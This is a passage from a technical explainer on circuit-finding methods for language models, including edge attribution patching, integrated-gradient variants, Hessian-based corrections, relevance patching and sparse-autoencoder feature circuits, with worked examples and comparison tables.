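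| Capital-Country | Complete "Tirana, the capital of" | Another capital |
| Subject-verb agreement | Choose a plural verb after "The keys on the cabinet" | "keys" becomes "key" |
| Hypernymy | Name the category after "diamonds, and other" | An example from another category |

The datasets ranged from 190 prompt pairs for capitals to 2,000 for verbs. For each task, the researchers scored every edge with EAP, with EAP-IG using five steps, and with exact activation patching. They also ran EAP-IG and activation patching with KL divergence. From each set of scores, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges and measured each circuit's faithfulness, going up to 2,000 edges if none was faithful.

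Exact patching shows how well EAP and EAP-IG could do without approximation error. On indirect object identification, the circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while the patching circuits quickly passed 0.8. This gap appeared with the logit difference but not with KL divergence. A faithfulness of 0.6 here still corresponds to a logit about 2.3 higher for "Mary" than for "John", compared with 3.8 in the full model. On gender bias, the gap was smaller and disappeared above 500 edges, and both gradient methods passed 0.8.

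Averaging the gradients helped on the other four tasks. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG was about 0.1 more faithful than EAP in the small circuits that are of most interest. On Capital-Country, it was at least 0.2 more faithful at every circuit size. Exact patching was not clearly the best method on either task.

On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges, and pruning removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP also gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which every other method ranked highly. Without that edge, the first MLP computes its output from the corrupted words and sends it to every later layer, which hundreds of well-chosen later edges cannot make up for.

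The gap was also large on hypernymy. At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, while the EAP circuit recovered only about half of the model's performance. Neither circuit from exact patching did as well as the EAP-IG circuit. Hanna and colleagues treat that result with caution, because a circuit can also score highly by omitting heads that hinder the task.

They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Wherever the two methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG was better. These tests used only 100 examples per task and did not include exact patching, which would have taken too long to compute. Most of the time went to measuring the circuits' faithfulness rather than scoring the edges.

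### Better circuits without better estimates

One would expect EAP-IG to find better circuits because it estimates patch effects more accurately. Hanna and colleagues had the exact effects of all 32,491 edges, so they could check, and the four comparisons they made do not agree:

| Comparison with exact patch effects | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of the scores | EAP-IG above 0.8 on every task, EAP always lower |
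| Average error | Hardly any difference, and large for both |
| Kendall correlation of the full rankings | EAP better |
| Shared edges among the top $n$ | EAP-IG better, but generally only below about 50 edges |

The first two results are compatible because correlation ignores scale. Estimates that are all double the true effects have a correlation of 1 with them but still have large errors. Pearson correlation also depends mostly on the few edges with extreme values, which are the ones a circuit needs.

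Kendall's measure, by contrast, counts the pairs of edges that appear in the same order in both rankings, and it weights every pair equally. Of the graph's roughly 528 million pairs, only 1,225 lie within the top 50 edges, and nearly all the rest are pairs of edges that matter very little. EAP can therefore score higher than EAP-IG on this measure and still produce a worse circuit. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG succeeds because it gives high scores to the edges on which performance depends.

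The simple functions used earlier make it easier to see why the errors are no smaller. Suppose two components both move from corrupted (0) to clean (1) along the path. For AND, the slope for either component equals the blend, so the five slopes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For OR, the slopes fall from 0.8 to 0. The table gives the loss each method predicts if only one component is corrupted.

| | Exact patch effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
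|---|---|---|---|
| One of two components of an AND gate | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One of two components of an OR gate | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Saturated attention score | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

EAP is exact for both gates, but EAP-IG gets them wrong because it blends the two components. EAP-IG corrects errors from curvature in a single component's response but adds new ones wherever components interact, so its average error can be about the same as EAP's.

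Some of the new errors help in finding faithful circuits. A faithful circuit needs at least one component of every OR gate. Exact patching scores both components 0, but EAP-IG scores them 0.4 and is likely to keep them. The faithfulness test corrupts most of the network, and gradients from partly corrupted prompts are closer to those conditions than a gradient from the intact model. This would also explain why EAP-IG's circuits for hypernymy beat those built from the exact effects it is supposed to approximate. Hanna and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they do point out that scoring each edge separately is an imperfect way to assemble a circuit, even without approximation error.

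### How much of the path is needed

Integrated gradients often needs hundreds of steps on photographs. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three of their tasks. The circuits for Greater-Than were unfaithful with two steps, but all the circuits were about equally faithful with three or more. They chose five to leave some margin.

They offer two explanations. Clean and corrupted prompts are probably much closer to each other than a photograph is to a black image, so the gradient has less room to vary between them. An accurate integral may also be unnecessary, since the method finds good circuits even though its scores are poor estimates. A third explanation follows from the formula. More steps bring the sum closer to its limit, but that limit is neither the patch effect nor a complete attribution, so there is little reason to expect more steps to produce better circuits.

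#### Other ways to blend

An appendix to the 2024 paper compares EAP-IG with three alternatives that take their gradients in other places.

The first method, which comes from work on circuits of learned features, blends activations instead of inputs. It moves the outputs of one sublayer at a time in a straight line from corrupted to clean and takes the gradients at steps along that line. Sublayers that depend on each other need separate runs. GPT-2 small has 25 sublayers before the logits, counting the embeddings, so five steps take 125 forward and backward passes instead of 5. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG.

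A second version, which Hanna and colleagues found in the code of the circuit-finding library AutoCircuit, avoids the extra runs by blending all nodes at once. Each node's output becomes a mixture of its corrupted value and the value it computes from its current inputs. Later nodes receive inputs that are already blended, so the corruption compounds with depth. For example, in a chain of three nodes that each pass on their input, with a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of 0, the outputs at the halfway point are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. This version did worse than EAP-IG on every task except indirect object identification.

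The third alternative has no path at all. It averages the gradient on the clean prompt with the gradient on the corrupted prompt:

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}\right).$$

The mean of the two ends is half the sum of the two directions that Chen and colleagues later used to recover OR edges. It needs two gradients, and EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement. EAP-IG with two steps also uses two gradients, one halfway along the path and one at the clean end, but it did worse than the mean of the two ends.

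So most of the improvement over EAP seems to come from including a gradient taken far from the clean prompt, and little from following the path between the prompts. If the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path, the mean of the gradients at the two ends equals the average over the whole path. For the AND and OR gates, this mean gives 1/2, the share that integrated gradients would assign, whereas averaging over five steps gives 0.6 and 0.4.

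The intermediate points matter when the network is saturated at both ends of the path and switches in between. Suppose an attention score moves from 6 to −6, so that a head attends almost entirely to a token in one prompt and almost ignores it in the other. The attention weight falls by 0.995. The slope is 0.0025 at both ends, so averaging the two gives a predicted fall of only 0.03, while averaging over five steps along the path gives 0.98. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, or whether it explains the result on subject-verb agreement. Averaging the two ends is a reasonable choice when the prompts are matched and compute is limited, and any paper claiming that a new method benefits from its path should compare the method with this average.

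### Overlap is not faithfulness

Before 2024, researchers mostly judged automatic methods by how many nodes or edges the resulting circuits shared with a circuit found by hand. EAP did well on that test. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification. Its faithfulness was 0 per cent, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51 per cent.

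A circuit can contain all the right heads but lack an edge that supplies them with information, and a count of shared nodes would not detect this. The reference circuit may also be part of the problem here. The researchers who mapped it left out the MLPs, so measuring overlap with it cannot show that a route through an MLP is missing.

Counting edges instead of nodes doesn't solve the problem. On subject-verb agreement, at about 250 edges and above, the EAP circuit shared more nodes and more edges with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. The EAP circuit was still unfaithful because it lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Overlap gives every edge the same weight. Hanna and colleagues suggest a measure that weights edges by their scores, which would require researchers to publish the scores with their circuits.

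The same question arises when researchers compare circuits across tasks to see whether a model reuses a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and added three closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Across all pairs, faithfulness on the other task correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Much of this correlation comes from the easy cases, where circuits share almost nothing or almost everything, so overlap is a weaker substitute for measuring faithfulness than it first appears.

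Moderate node overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of how well one performs the other's task. The circuits for hypernymy and Capital-Country had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of shared nodes divided by the number that appear in either). The hypernymy circuit recovered 0.61 of the performance on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit recovered only 0.2 of the performance on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The hypernymy circuit is much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks. The share of one circuit's nodes that the other contains does depend on direction, and using it instead captured this case but overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

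### The method in 2026

EAP-IG has become a standard tool. *CircuitKIT* recommends it as the default among thirteen algorithms, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have extended it from whole tasks to single prompts. But it is not interchangeable with other methods. Li and Subramani compared it with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average.

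Recent studies apply this method to behaviour much less tidy than verb agreement. Cheng and colleagues studied steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden activations to make it refuse a request or comply with one. Their pair is the same text with and without the vector, so a blend is the text with a scaled-down version of the vector added at the steered layer. They used ten steps, placed at the midpoints of the intervals. Using midpoints takes no extra computation and, as the table for the attention head suggests, makes the sum more accurate.

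In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 8 to 11 per cent of the edges from the steered layer onwards recovered 85 per cent of the effect. That is a larger share than the 1 to 2 per cent that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, though the circuit has to account for whole responses instead of a single next word. Circuits for vectors obtained by different training methods shared about 90 per cent of their edges. Cheng and colleagues also ran each vector with the circuits found for the others and recovered most of the effect, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than a tenth.

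Zhao and colleagues looked for the components that make two 3-billion-parameter models report high confidence in wrong answers. The clean prompt contained the model's own wrong answer, and the corrupted prompt contained the correct one. The metric was the average logit of high-confidence numbers, such as 90, minus the average for low-confidence numbers, such as 15. Using five steps along the path, they scored between 500,000 and 700,000 edges. Circuits of 2,000 to 3,000 edges recovered at least 70 per cent of the effect, and recovery levelled off above 85 per cent for larger circuits.

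Zhao and colleagues then replaced the output of each of the ten highest-scoring components with its corrupted value, one component at a time. In the Llama model, replacing the outputs of several high-scoring early MLPs had no effect. They conclude that these MLPs only relay information and do not drive the overconfidence. But they replaced outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so the test could have missed MLPs that contribute to the overconfidence at earlier tokens, where the two answers differ. A blended input changes every position at once, and the gradient scores may reflect effects that replacing an output at one position cannot produce.

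## Correcting the error that remains

Attribution patching misses curvature in the network's response to a patch, and EAP-IG mixes interactions between components into its scores. Later methods add a curvature term, estimate the typical error from a few exact patches, change the rules of the backward pass, or integrate along a different path. Some are designed to match the effects that patching measures, and others to find more faithful circuits.

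### Adding curvature

Let $L(a)$ be the metric as a function of the activation to be patched, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the Taylor expansion by one term:

$$L(a + \delta) - L(a) = \nabla L(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + r.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $a$. The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate, the second is its leading error, and the remainder $r$ shrinks with the cube of the patch's size. Zhang and Wang add the second term to the estimate.

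A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers at each position, so its Hessian there has 4,096 entries. The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, which one can compute without the full matrix:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of $L$ at $a$, and keep the record of that computation.
2. Form the single number $g \cdot \delta$, with $\delta$ held fixed, and run a second backward pass from it. The result is $H\delta$.
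3. Take the dot product with $\delta$ and halve it.

For a large patch the corrected estimate can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and apply the corrected estimate to each. Take $L = a^3$, with $a$ going from 1 to 0, so that the true change is −1:

| Estimate | Predicted change | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | −3 | 2 |
| One HVP step | 0 | 1 |
| Two HVP steps | −0.75 | 0.25 |
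| Five HVP steps | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| Ten gradients, at the midpoints of ten intervals | −0.9975 | 0.0025 |

At $a = 1$ the slope is 3 and the second derivative is 6, so one step gives $-3 + 3 = 0$. With two steps, the move from 1 to 0.5 gives $-1.5 + 0.75 = -0.75$, and the move from 0.5 to 0 gives $-0.375 + 0.375 = 0$. With $K$ steps, each step leaves an error of $1/K^3$, so the total error is $1/K^2$.

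The last row uses no second derivatives. It averages gradients at well-placed points, which is hard to improve on when the function is smooth. It takes ten backward passes, the same number as five HVP steps, but its error is 16 times smaller.

#### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patch rather than from the patched component. For MLP neurons patched before their nonlinearity $f$, they compared the second derivative of the metric with $f''$, the curvature of the nonlinearity. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with $f''$ produced errors above 750 per cent.

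This test is unfair to the local explanation. If the neuron's input is $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 L}{dz^2} = L''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2 + L'(f(z))\, f''(z),$$

where $L'$ and $L''$ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The local curvature enters multiplied by $L'$, which differs in size and sign from one neuron to the next. Without that factor, $f''$ has the wrong scale and often the wrong sign.

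The neuron's own nonlinearity seems to matter a great deal, judging by other results in the same paper. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the median error was 35 per cent for neurons patched before the nonlinearity and 6 per cent for neurons patched after it. The HVP correction reduced the first error to 16 per cent and barely changed the second. Patching neurons after the nonlinearity, as Kramár and colleagues do, therefore avoids most of the error without extra computation. For attention head outputs, the downstream explanation does hold, because the head's own softmax comes before the patch.

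#### Results on attention heads

For their main comparison, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest true patch effects in each task. They averaged the errors of the estimates for these heads and divided by the range of the true effects:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
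| Pythia-410M, indirect object identification | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object identification | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – |

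On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots, as in the cubic example, and more than doubles the error. With five steps, the error no longer increases, but most of the original error remains.

Correcting the estimates can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 (counting from 0) detects repeated names in the Mary-and-John sentence. Its true effect is 0.77, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.17 and ranks it 27th. One HVP step raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th, so a circuit made of the 20 highest-scoring heads would include it only after the correction. Overall agreement with the true ranking hardly changes, with a Kendall correlation of 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after.

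Unlike EAP-IG, which moves everything together, the integrated gradients in this table move one head at a time, so with enough steps they should recover each head's exact patch effect.

Zhang and Wang compared five HVP steps with ten steps of these per-head integrated gradients, since both take ten backward passes per head. HVP won on two of the nine tasks, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, and tied on the other seven. One of the ties was GPT-2's Greater-Than task, where HVP did better by almost ten points but the difference was not statistically significant.

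They also report that on Pythia-410M, five HVP steps gave an error of 18.03 per cent, compared with 18.47 per cent for integrated gradients with 35 steps, and used less than a third of the computation. But integrated gradients with only ten steps had a lower error than either, 17.26 per cent, even though the error should fall as the number of steps grows. On the factual tasks, too, both methods level off at nearly the same high error. Some of the measured error must therefore come from something other than a coarse approximation of the integral, but it is unclear what.

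#### A score for unreliable estimates

The same calculation yields a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of an estimate as the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla L(a) \cdot \delta|}.$$

Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. For the head in layer 4 the score is 1.32, because the correction is larger than the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those had errors that large.

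Zhang and Wang recommend scoring all components, flagging the unreliable ones and correcting only those. They report 97 per cent of the benefit for 28 per cent of the computation. However, the numerator of the score is twice the one-step correction, so computing a component's score already gives that correction, and flagging can only save the computation needed for further steps.

### What a curvature correction costs

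Patching a head exactly takes one extra forward pass. A Hessian-vector product for that head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, which is more compute than the exact patch it is meant to replace.

Zhang and Wang propose using one joint product for all components, which takes two backward passes per prompt. However, the joint product includes the interactions between components. Take the AND gate $z_1 z_2$, where both components are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The gradient estimate for corrupting $z_1$ alone is −1, which is exact, and the second derivative in $z_1$ alone is 0. The joint product also includes the mixed derivative, which adds $+\tfrac12$ and makes the estimate $-\tfrac12$. Integrated gradients assign the same share, and the two methods agree for every quadratic function. A joint correction therefore moves the scores away from patch effects wherever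 components interact.

The interactions are large in practice. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and a colleague, reports results for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on indirect object identification. The combined size of a head's interactions with the other heads was typically 77 times the head's own curvature.

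The distinction also affects the claim that HVP is the only second-order correction feasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Zhang and Wang estimate that per-head integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that size. But by their own count, ten steps of integrated gradients need as many backward passes per head as five HVP steps, and they report five-step results for all four large-model tasks. The claim makes sense only if the HVP corrections for different heads share their passes, in which case the corrections again include interactions between heads. Zhang and Wang also needed the heads' true effects to measure the errors, so exact patching was feasible at this scale.

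The follow-up timed the alternatives on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 in each layer. The HVP and integrated gradients corrections covered the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. These are the results for indirect object identification, where the error is the sum of all errors divided by the sum of all true effects, ignoring signs:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
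| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Same, with exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Four HVP steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 132 |
| Four-point integrated gradients for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 74 |
| Guided-AP (described below) | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0 | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with four HVP steps took longer than patching the whole layer. Integrated gradients gave the same accuracy in little more than half the time. On another model, Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues calculate that one HVP takes as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because patches can run in batches. Extra computation is better used to measure isolated effects directly than to correct estimates of them.

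### Learning the error from exact patches

An exact patch reveals a component's true effect and also the error of its gradient estimate. If other components have similar errors, that one measurement can improve their estimates as well. This is the idea behind Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues. For a single prompt it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer by attribution patching.
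2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate into eight equal groups, and patch 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that still lacks an exact value.

Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01, which total 0.13 ignoring signs. Shifting all five estimates by 0.03 reduces the total to 0.06, although it makes the last estimate worse. The shift helps when most errors have the same sign and similar sizes. But it uses the 64 patches in step 2, which could have gone to neurons with larger estimates.

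Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same running time on exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower across three tasks on Gemma-2-9B, and 11 to 24 per cent lower on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The median had to come from a representative sample. When they took it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

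This gain is less useful for finding circuits than it looks from the percentages. Adding the same number to all the estimates of unmeasured effects does not change their order, though it can change their order by absolute value. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction mainly helps researchers who need to know the sizes of many small effects.

#### Errors that recur across prompts

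The second version learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and added these averages to the estimated mean effects on 100 new prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error in the mean effects by 75 per cent on one model and 79 per cent on another, without any exact patches on the new prompts.

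On indirect object identification, the correction failed for one of the two models, raising Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52 per cent. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true mean error and is less than twice as large. If the true mean error is 0.1, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. Zhang and colleagues patched the heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and they suspect that the errors on those prompts were not typical.

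The calibration also takes computation. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it makes up for this after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. Many circuit studies use fewer, and for an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates was better in every setting.

### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the rules of the backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

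In practice, the rules work by treating part of each nonlinear step as a constant during the backward pass:

- In normalisation, RelP holds the length of the residual stream fixed, as Nanda's fix for attribution patching does.
- The activation function GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP holds the factor fixed.
- Some newer models multiply two signals together in each MLP. RelP halves the gradient through the product.

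A further rule holds attention weights fixed, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

The GELU rule gives a coefficient of $\Phi(x)$, which equals $\mathrm{GELU}(x)/x$. This is the average slope between 0 and $x$, so it does not vanish where the function happens to be flat. GELU has such a flat point near $x = -0.75$. The table shows what each method predicts when a patch replaces −0.75 with another value:

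| Corrupted value | True change in output | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

RelP is exact if the corrupted value is 0. If it is 2, RelP underestimates the change but does not miss it entirely. If it is −1.5, RelP gets the sign wrong. Its coefficient depends only on the clean activation, so it stays the same whatever the corrupted value is.

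The halving rule has a similar limit. It works for $x \cdot x$, where the patched activation feeds both factors. As $x$ goes from 1 to 0, the gradient estimate is −2, and halving it gives the true change of −1. When a patch changes only one factor, as in the AND gate, the gradient estimate is already exact, so halving it gives only half the true change.

#### Giving up implementation invariance

RelP does not satisfy implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same attributions. Its rules act on particular operations, so its coefficients depend on the function's implementation.

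Suppose one network divides a positive number $x$ by its length, which always gives 1, and another network ignores $x$ and returns 1. The gradient is 0 in both. RelP holds the length fixed, so $x$ gets a coefficient of $1/x$ in the first network and 0 in the second. If a patch changes $x$ from 2 to 1, RelP predicts that the first network's output will fall by 0.5, but the output stays at 1.

DeepLIFT, as shown earlier, also lacks this property. This was a serious objection for input attribution, since a user of a classifier may not care how it computes its answer. It is a weaker objection for circuit finding, which studies the internal computation, so two networks that compute the same function differently should have different circuits. The false prediction in the example is the more practical concern.

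In exchange, RelP often comes much closer to the results of patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts in eight models and calculated the correlation between the estimated and true effects. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
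| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The gains are largest for the residual stream and the MLPs, where Nanda had found the linear estimate weakest. A few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation, so the large gains for MLPs in GPT-2 may be due largely to the first MLP, which attribution patching estimates badly. RelP was also much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. All these results come from one task, and the rules must be chosen separately for each architecture.

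Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, well below the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Some disagreement is expected, since RelP takes its coefficients from the clean run alone and EAP-IG averages over partly corrupted runs, but the difference in overlap means that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of task.

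#### Attention that moves elsewhere

GIM, a method by Joakim Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through the attention softmax. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so when it attends less to one token, it attends more to the others. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that both carry the value 1. If a patch removes the head's attention to one of them, the other gets the full weight and the output is still 1. The gradient with respect to either token's attention score is 0, so both look unimportant.

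This is an OR gate inside a single head. As Zhang and Wang describe it, GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that accounts for this self-repair, so that redundant tokens no longer cancel each other's credit. The resulting scores should help find circuits that include both tokens. But the change can also make the estimate of a single patch's effect worse, because the original gradient correctly reflected what happens when only one token is patched.

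### A path around flat regions

*EAP-GP*, a method presented at NeurIPS in 2025, keeps the ordinary gradient but takes it at different points. EAP-IG blends the two prompts in fixed proportions, so some of its few steps may fall where the network is saturated and add almost nothing to the score. EAP-GP instead builds a path that avoids saturated regions.

Such a path has to depend on the network and the metric, so the method generally loses linearity, as guided integrated gradients does. The path also need not resemble any blend of the two prompts.

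The published comparison with EAP and EAP-IG shows the clearest gains for small circuits. For a task that links countries and their capitals, the scores of the circuits were:

| Share of edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 44% | 75% | 83% |
| 1.6% | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| 3.2% | 87% | 92% | 94% |

On subject-verb agreement, EAP-GP did better for the smallest circuits, but EAP-IG was slightly ahead for circuits with at least 2 per cent of the edges. On indirect object identification, neither method was consistently ahead, and they differed by less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement over EAP on the countries task therefore came from averaging gradients, and the new path added less. It would be useful to compare EAP-GP with the simple mean of the clean and corrupted gradients.

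### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

A correction can bring every score closer to its patch effect without improving the circuit, because a faithfulness test corrupts many parts at once. Zhang and colleagues caution that low error in estimates of individual effects does not imply a faithful circuit.

Even so, more accurate scores often help. Zhang and Wang built circuits from HVP scores and tested them on MIB, the circuit-finding benchmark introduced earlier. One of its two measures rewards circuits for recovering performance, and the other penalises any departure from the full model's performance. With five steps, HVP beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six combinations of model and task. This is evidence that accurate scores are useful, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to compute them, because Zhang and Wang calculated a separate correction for each edge.

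The exception was indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B. EAP-IG scored 3.29 on the first measure and HVP only 2.15, although HVP, unlike EAP-IG, is designed to estimate isolated patch effects. On the second measure, plain EAP did best. Redundant components, which exact patch effects miss, could produce this pattern, but Zhang and Wang did not test that explanation.

GIM's results on individual components are mixed. In a comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, it lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent. But in the main comparison, of the five most important heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18 to 55 per cent. Zhang and Wang do not take this as evidence against GIM for its intended use, because its designers wanted faithful circuits of edges, not accurate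 scores for single heads.

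## Attribution between learned features, neurons and parameters

A circuit made of attention heads and MLPs shows where a computation takes place, but often doesn't show what is being computed, because a single head or MLP does many unrelated things. Individual neurons can be just as hard to interpret. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers have therefore tried to score smaller or better-chosen units, including directions learned from the network's activations and pieces of its weight matrices.

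### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon.$$

Each direction $v_i$ is called a feature, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises the error and the total activity, and the penalty on activity keeps most features inactive on any given input. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

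A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains why this helps with circuits. An SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing the effect of one feature on another through an MLP involves all of those neurons. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, so its features can connect to one another without passing through any neurons.

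### Circuits of sparse features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained separate SAEs on the embeddings and on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each feature and each SAE error term is a node at every token position. They included the error terms because these account for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and without them the graph would describe a different model.

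The obvious way to compute gradients for these nodes gives every feature a gradient of 0. The code obtains the error by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from $x$, then adds the error back to the reconstruction, so raising a feature's activity raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount. To prevent this, Marks and colleagues treat the error as a constant when they compute the gradients for features.

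They considered scoring nodes either by ordinary attribution patching or by averaging the gradient over ten points on a straight line between the node's corrupted and clean activations. Hanna and colleagues later compared this second method, which blends activations, with EAP-IG. They tested both methods against exact patch effects on 30 inputs. Ordinary attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of the first MLP and the residual stream in early layers. Averaging improved those estimates considerably, so they used it for their experiments. Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable in much the same places.

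For an edge from node $u$ to node $d$, the score multiplies two slopes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} \cdot (u' - u),$$

where $u'$ is the corrupted value of $u$ and $L$ is the metric. Both slopes come from the clean run alone. The saturation errors that averaging reduces for nodes can therefore still affect the edges.

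Edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers need a further correction, because part of the effect passes through the attention layer or MLP in between, which has its own edges. Suppose raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 3 in total. If it also raises an MLP feature by 2, and each unit of that feature raises $d$ by 1, then 2 of the 3 pass through the MLP, which leaves the direct edge with a slope of 1.

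#### Faithfulness and the error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement in four types of sentence. They set the nodes outside the circuit to their average activations over the dataset instead of their corrupted activations, so a faithfulness of 0 means every node is set to its average. They also left the first two layers intact, because features there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit.

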